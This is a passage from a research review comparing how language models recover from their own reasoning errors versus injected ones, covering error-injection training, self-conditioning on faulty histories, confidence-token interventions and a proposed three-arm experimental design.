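The coverage test checks whether the injector can produce a given wrong value at a given point, but not how often training combines that value with a step the model gets wrong by itself.

Suppose a model miscalculates 2% of steps, would repeat the same mistakes if it redid them, and checks a step by redoing it and comparing the results. An injector that picks steps at random will place 98% of its errors at steps the model calculates correctly. When the model checks one of these, the results differ and it writes the correct value. When it checks one of its own errors, it gets the same wrong value again, so the check doesn't detect the error.

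This model would correct 98% of synthetic errors and none of its own, even if the injector could produce every error the model makes. If the injector wrote the model's usual wrong value 15% of the time at the difficult steps, only 3 in 1,000 synthetic errors would match a natural error in both place and value, so training would contain few examples of natural errors.

The real models did better than this on natural errors, so the account can't be complete. It does fit the repeated wrong steps, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the model still assigns the original step the highest probability. They also suggest that a model may learn to check a step without learning to change its calculation based on the result.

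Difficulty could also explain part of the gap. The synthetic errors were inserted at random places in correct solutions, while the natural ones occurred where a model had failed, at steps that are probably harder to check and redo whatever wrong value appears there. Wu and colleagues designed the Sudoku task partly to address this, because checking a move is much easier than finding one. Recognition also fell sharply in Sudoku, so the difficulty of checking is not the whole explanation. But a cleaner comparison would place a synthetic error and a natural error after the same prefix.

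The experiment shows that the same model can respond very differently to two sets of errors whose values overlap almost completely. However, it tests a training method on small models and two narrow tasks, and it doesn't measure how far injected errors mislead researchers who study an ordinary model.

Having another language model write the errors doesn't easily solve the problem. Wu and colleagues tried this in early experiments and found that the errors were often implausible or came with an admission that they were mistakes.

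### Errors that make later errors more likely

An error can also affect steps that don't use the wrong value. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires almost no reasoning. A model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between -99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one of the words and has to add that word's number to a running total.

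A turn counts as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake doesn't make later turns count as mistakes. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on, whereas a constant error rate would have kept it flat. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes.

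The decline could come from the conversation's growing length or from the errors in it. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any decline from the first turn comes from length. The further decline as the share of errors rises comes from the errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

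Accuracy fell with both the length of the history and the share of errors in it. Length had less effect on larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of errors rose. We would expect this pattern if a model treats mistakes as signs of a careless writer.

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were an exception, with accuracy at turn 100 staying about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. The models may also have considered each turn more independently because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers.

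An experiment with ordinary step-by-step prompting doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Gemma 3 models became less accurate as errors increased even though their earlier reasoning stayed in the history, but they hadn't been trained like the Qwen3 thinking models. Changing only the answers also leaves the correct reasoning beside them, so the model may be reacting to the contradiction between the two. Sinha and colleagues therefore generated faulty reasoning as well, which required them to choose where in the reasoning each mistake occurred.

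### Do uncontrolled runs match the injected histories?

The declining accuracy in ordinary runs is consistent with self-conditioning, but Sinha and colleagues don't report a comparison of accuracy at turn 100 between ordinary runs and injected histories with the same share of errors.

Accuracy after injected errors may differ from accuracy after the model's own errors for two reasons. First, in an ordinary run, a single slip shifts every later total, so the record may contain 50 wrong totals in a row even though the model added the right amount 49 times. An injected history with 50 wrong totals may contain 50 separate slips, which could look like much stronger evidence of carelessness. Second, natural errors may cluster in runs whose numbers are hard for the model to add. Those runs would have lower accuracy at turn 100 even if the earlier mistakes had no influence.

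A direct test would stop an ordinary run before turn 100 and continue it from two histories, one as the model wrote it and one with every total corrected. The histories would otherwise be identical, so the difference in accuracy would be the effect of the model's own errors in that run.

Sinha and colleagues also studied failures in more realistic settings, reading annotated records of failed agents on three benchmarks to find those that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures fit this pattern on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on the shopping task WebShop and 48% on the household simulation ALFWorld. The records include only failures, so we can't tell from them how often successful agents made similar mistakes and recovered. A hard task can also cause both the first mistake and the later ones.

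The model also stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns. This is further evidence of self-conditioning, but it doesn't isolate the effect, because a shorter history contains less text as well as fewer errors.

### Starting from natural errors

Another approach leaves the natural error in place and changes something next to it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* uses problems that a model solves on some attempts and fails on others, which limits confounding by difficulty. Four models attempted math problems eight times each, and Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each faulty solution. In a test on 100 solutions with known errors, it identified the exact step in 85.

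The models had to state their confidence after every step. Their ratings were almost useless for finding errors, averaging between 95% and 99.9% at the very step where a solution went wrong. The experiment then cut solutions after the first error, replaced the ratings with either 95% or 10%, and sampled eight continuations. It did the same after sound steps at similar depths in other solutions. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer:

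| Model | Natural error, 95% | Natural error, 10% | Sound step, 95% | Sound step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

A low rating helped after an error but did harm after a sound step. For Llama, an outside monitor that triggered the low rating would have to be right at least 56% of the time for the benefit to exceed the harm. The low rating seems to work by making the model reconsider, whether or not there is an error. When the prompt also told Llama to re-examine its work after a low rating, it backtracked in 92% of continuations, both after errors and after sound steps.

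With a 95% rating, success was 65 to 92 percentage points lower after a natural error than after a sound step. This difference shouldn't be treated as the effect of the error, because the two groups come from different prefixes and the sound steps were taken only from solutions that stayed free of errors to the end. A typical sound step would have a lower success rate, since some solutions go wrong later. The effect of the ratings doesn't have this problem because each comparison between 10% and 95% uses the same prefixes.

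With their original ratings, the models recovered from 3–21% of natural errors, while the models that Yee and colleagues tested recovered from 32–79% of small injected errors on GSM8K. The models, problems and selection rules all differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the errors being natural.

### Passing a trace to another model

If a model fails to correct its errors because it would make them again, a different model of similar ability might correct more of them. Researchers can test this by having one model continue another's trace.

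Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with complete natural traces. Three versions of Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of training solved addition problems, then each read the others' traces and gave a final answer. Accuracy depended mainly on which version had written the trace. The three versions did about equally well when they read the same traces, and all did best with traces from the final version.

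In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, a similar exchange gave the opposite result. After an edit 30% of the way through a trace, the strong model QwQ-32B succeeded in 97% to 99% of cases, and a weak 1.5-billion-parameter model in 65% to 67%, regardless of which of three models had begun the trace. This is probably because a model that receives 30% of a trace has to do most of the reasoning itself, while a model that reads a finished trace can take the answer from it.

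Neither experiment isolates natural errors. Whole traces by different models differ in much more than their mistakes, and the partial traces came from problems that every model had already solved. To test for shared blind spots, a researcher would cut traces just after a natural error and compare how often the model that made the error and a different model recover from it.

### Comparing three continuations from one prefix

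A design with three groups of continuations, or arms, can connect the two kinds of evidence. It works as follows:

1. Sample traces from problems that the model sometimes solves, find the first error in each faulty trace, and cut the trace just before it.
2. Sample the next step from that prefix until the model writes a sound one.
3. Write an injected error for the same prefix, matched to the natural one in kind and size but with a different value.
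4. Sample many continuations after the natural error, the sound step and the injected error, and count how often each group succeeds.

Let $s(x)$, $n(x)$ and $i(x)$ be the success rates after the sound step, the natural error and the injected error at prefix $x$. Averaged over the prefixes,

$$\text{natural effect} = E[s(x) - n(x)], \qquad \text{injected effect} = E[s(x) - i(x)]$$

Because all three arms share a prefix, the difficulty of the problem and the earlier reasoning can't bias either effect. A prefix enters the sample only when the model makes an error there, so prefixes where errors are common get more weight. This weighting produced the 28.5 points in the invented example.

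In that example, the success rate would be 54.5% after a sound step and 26% after a natural error. Suppose it is 40% after a matched injected error. The injected effect is then 14.5 points, about half of the natural effect. Since both errors occur at the same place after the same text, the difference must come from their content. Injecting the same kind of error at randomly chosen prefixes would show how much the place matters.

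An injected error that exactly copies a natural one would have the same effect, just as a typed 38 has the same effect as a sampled 38. The comparison is meant to show whether the errors researchers typically write have the same effects as the errors a model typically makes.

The design is hard to apply at prefixes where the model almost never writes a sound step, because the comparison needs sound steps that the model wrote itself. If it writes one in every 50 attempts, collecting 20 takes about 1,000 samples. Researchers who drop such prefixes should report how many, because dropping them removes the places where the model is most reliably wrong. They could instead use a correct step from another model, but that would introduce an off-policy edit.

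Mistakes in locating the first error also bias the comparison. If a judge marks a step after the real error, the real error remains in the prefix of all three arms and makes the natural error look less harmful. A judge that can see the whole trace may mark the error too late, as the judge in He and colleagues' experiment often did. It is safer to have the judge assess each step without seeing what follows, and to apply the same check to the sound alternatives. Researchers should also include natural errors from which the model recovered, because starting only from failed traces favors the most harmful errors and the hardest prefixes.

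Several of the experiments already contain parts of this design:

| Experiment | Natural error | Sound alternative | Injected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Yes, from the clean-trained version | No | Yes, in other solutions |
| Sinha and colleagues | Yes, in uncontrolled runs | An error-free history | Yes, at chosen rates |
| *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* | Yes | Yes, in other solutions | No, only confidence ratings |
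| *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* | No | A correct step by another model | Yes, at the same point |

None of these four studies continues all three arms from the same prefix. Wu and colleagues came close, because their coverage test placed synthetic errors exactly where a natural error had occurred, but they used those errors only to count matches. Qwen's correction rate fell from 99% to 40%. Sampling continuations from the synthetic errors, and from correct steps sampled at the same points, would show how much of that fall comes from the wrong values and how much from the difficulty of the steps.
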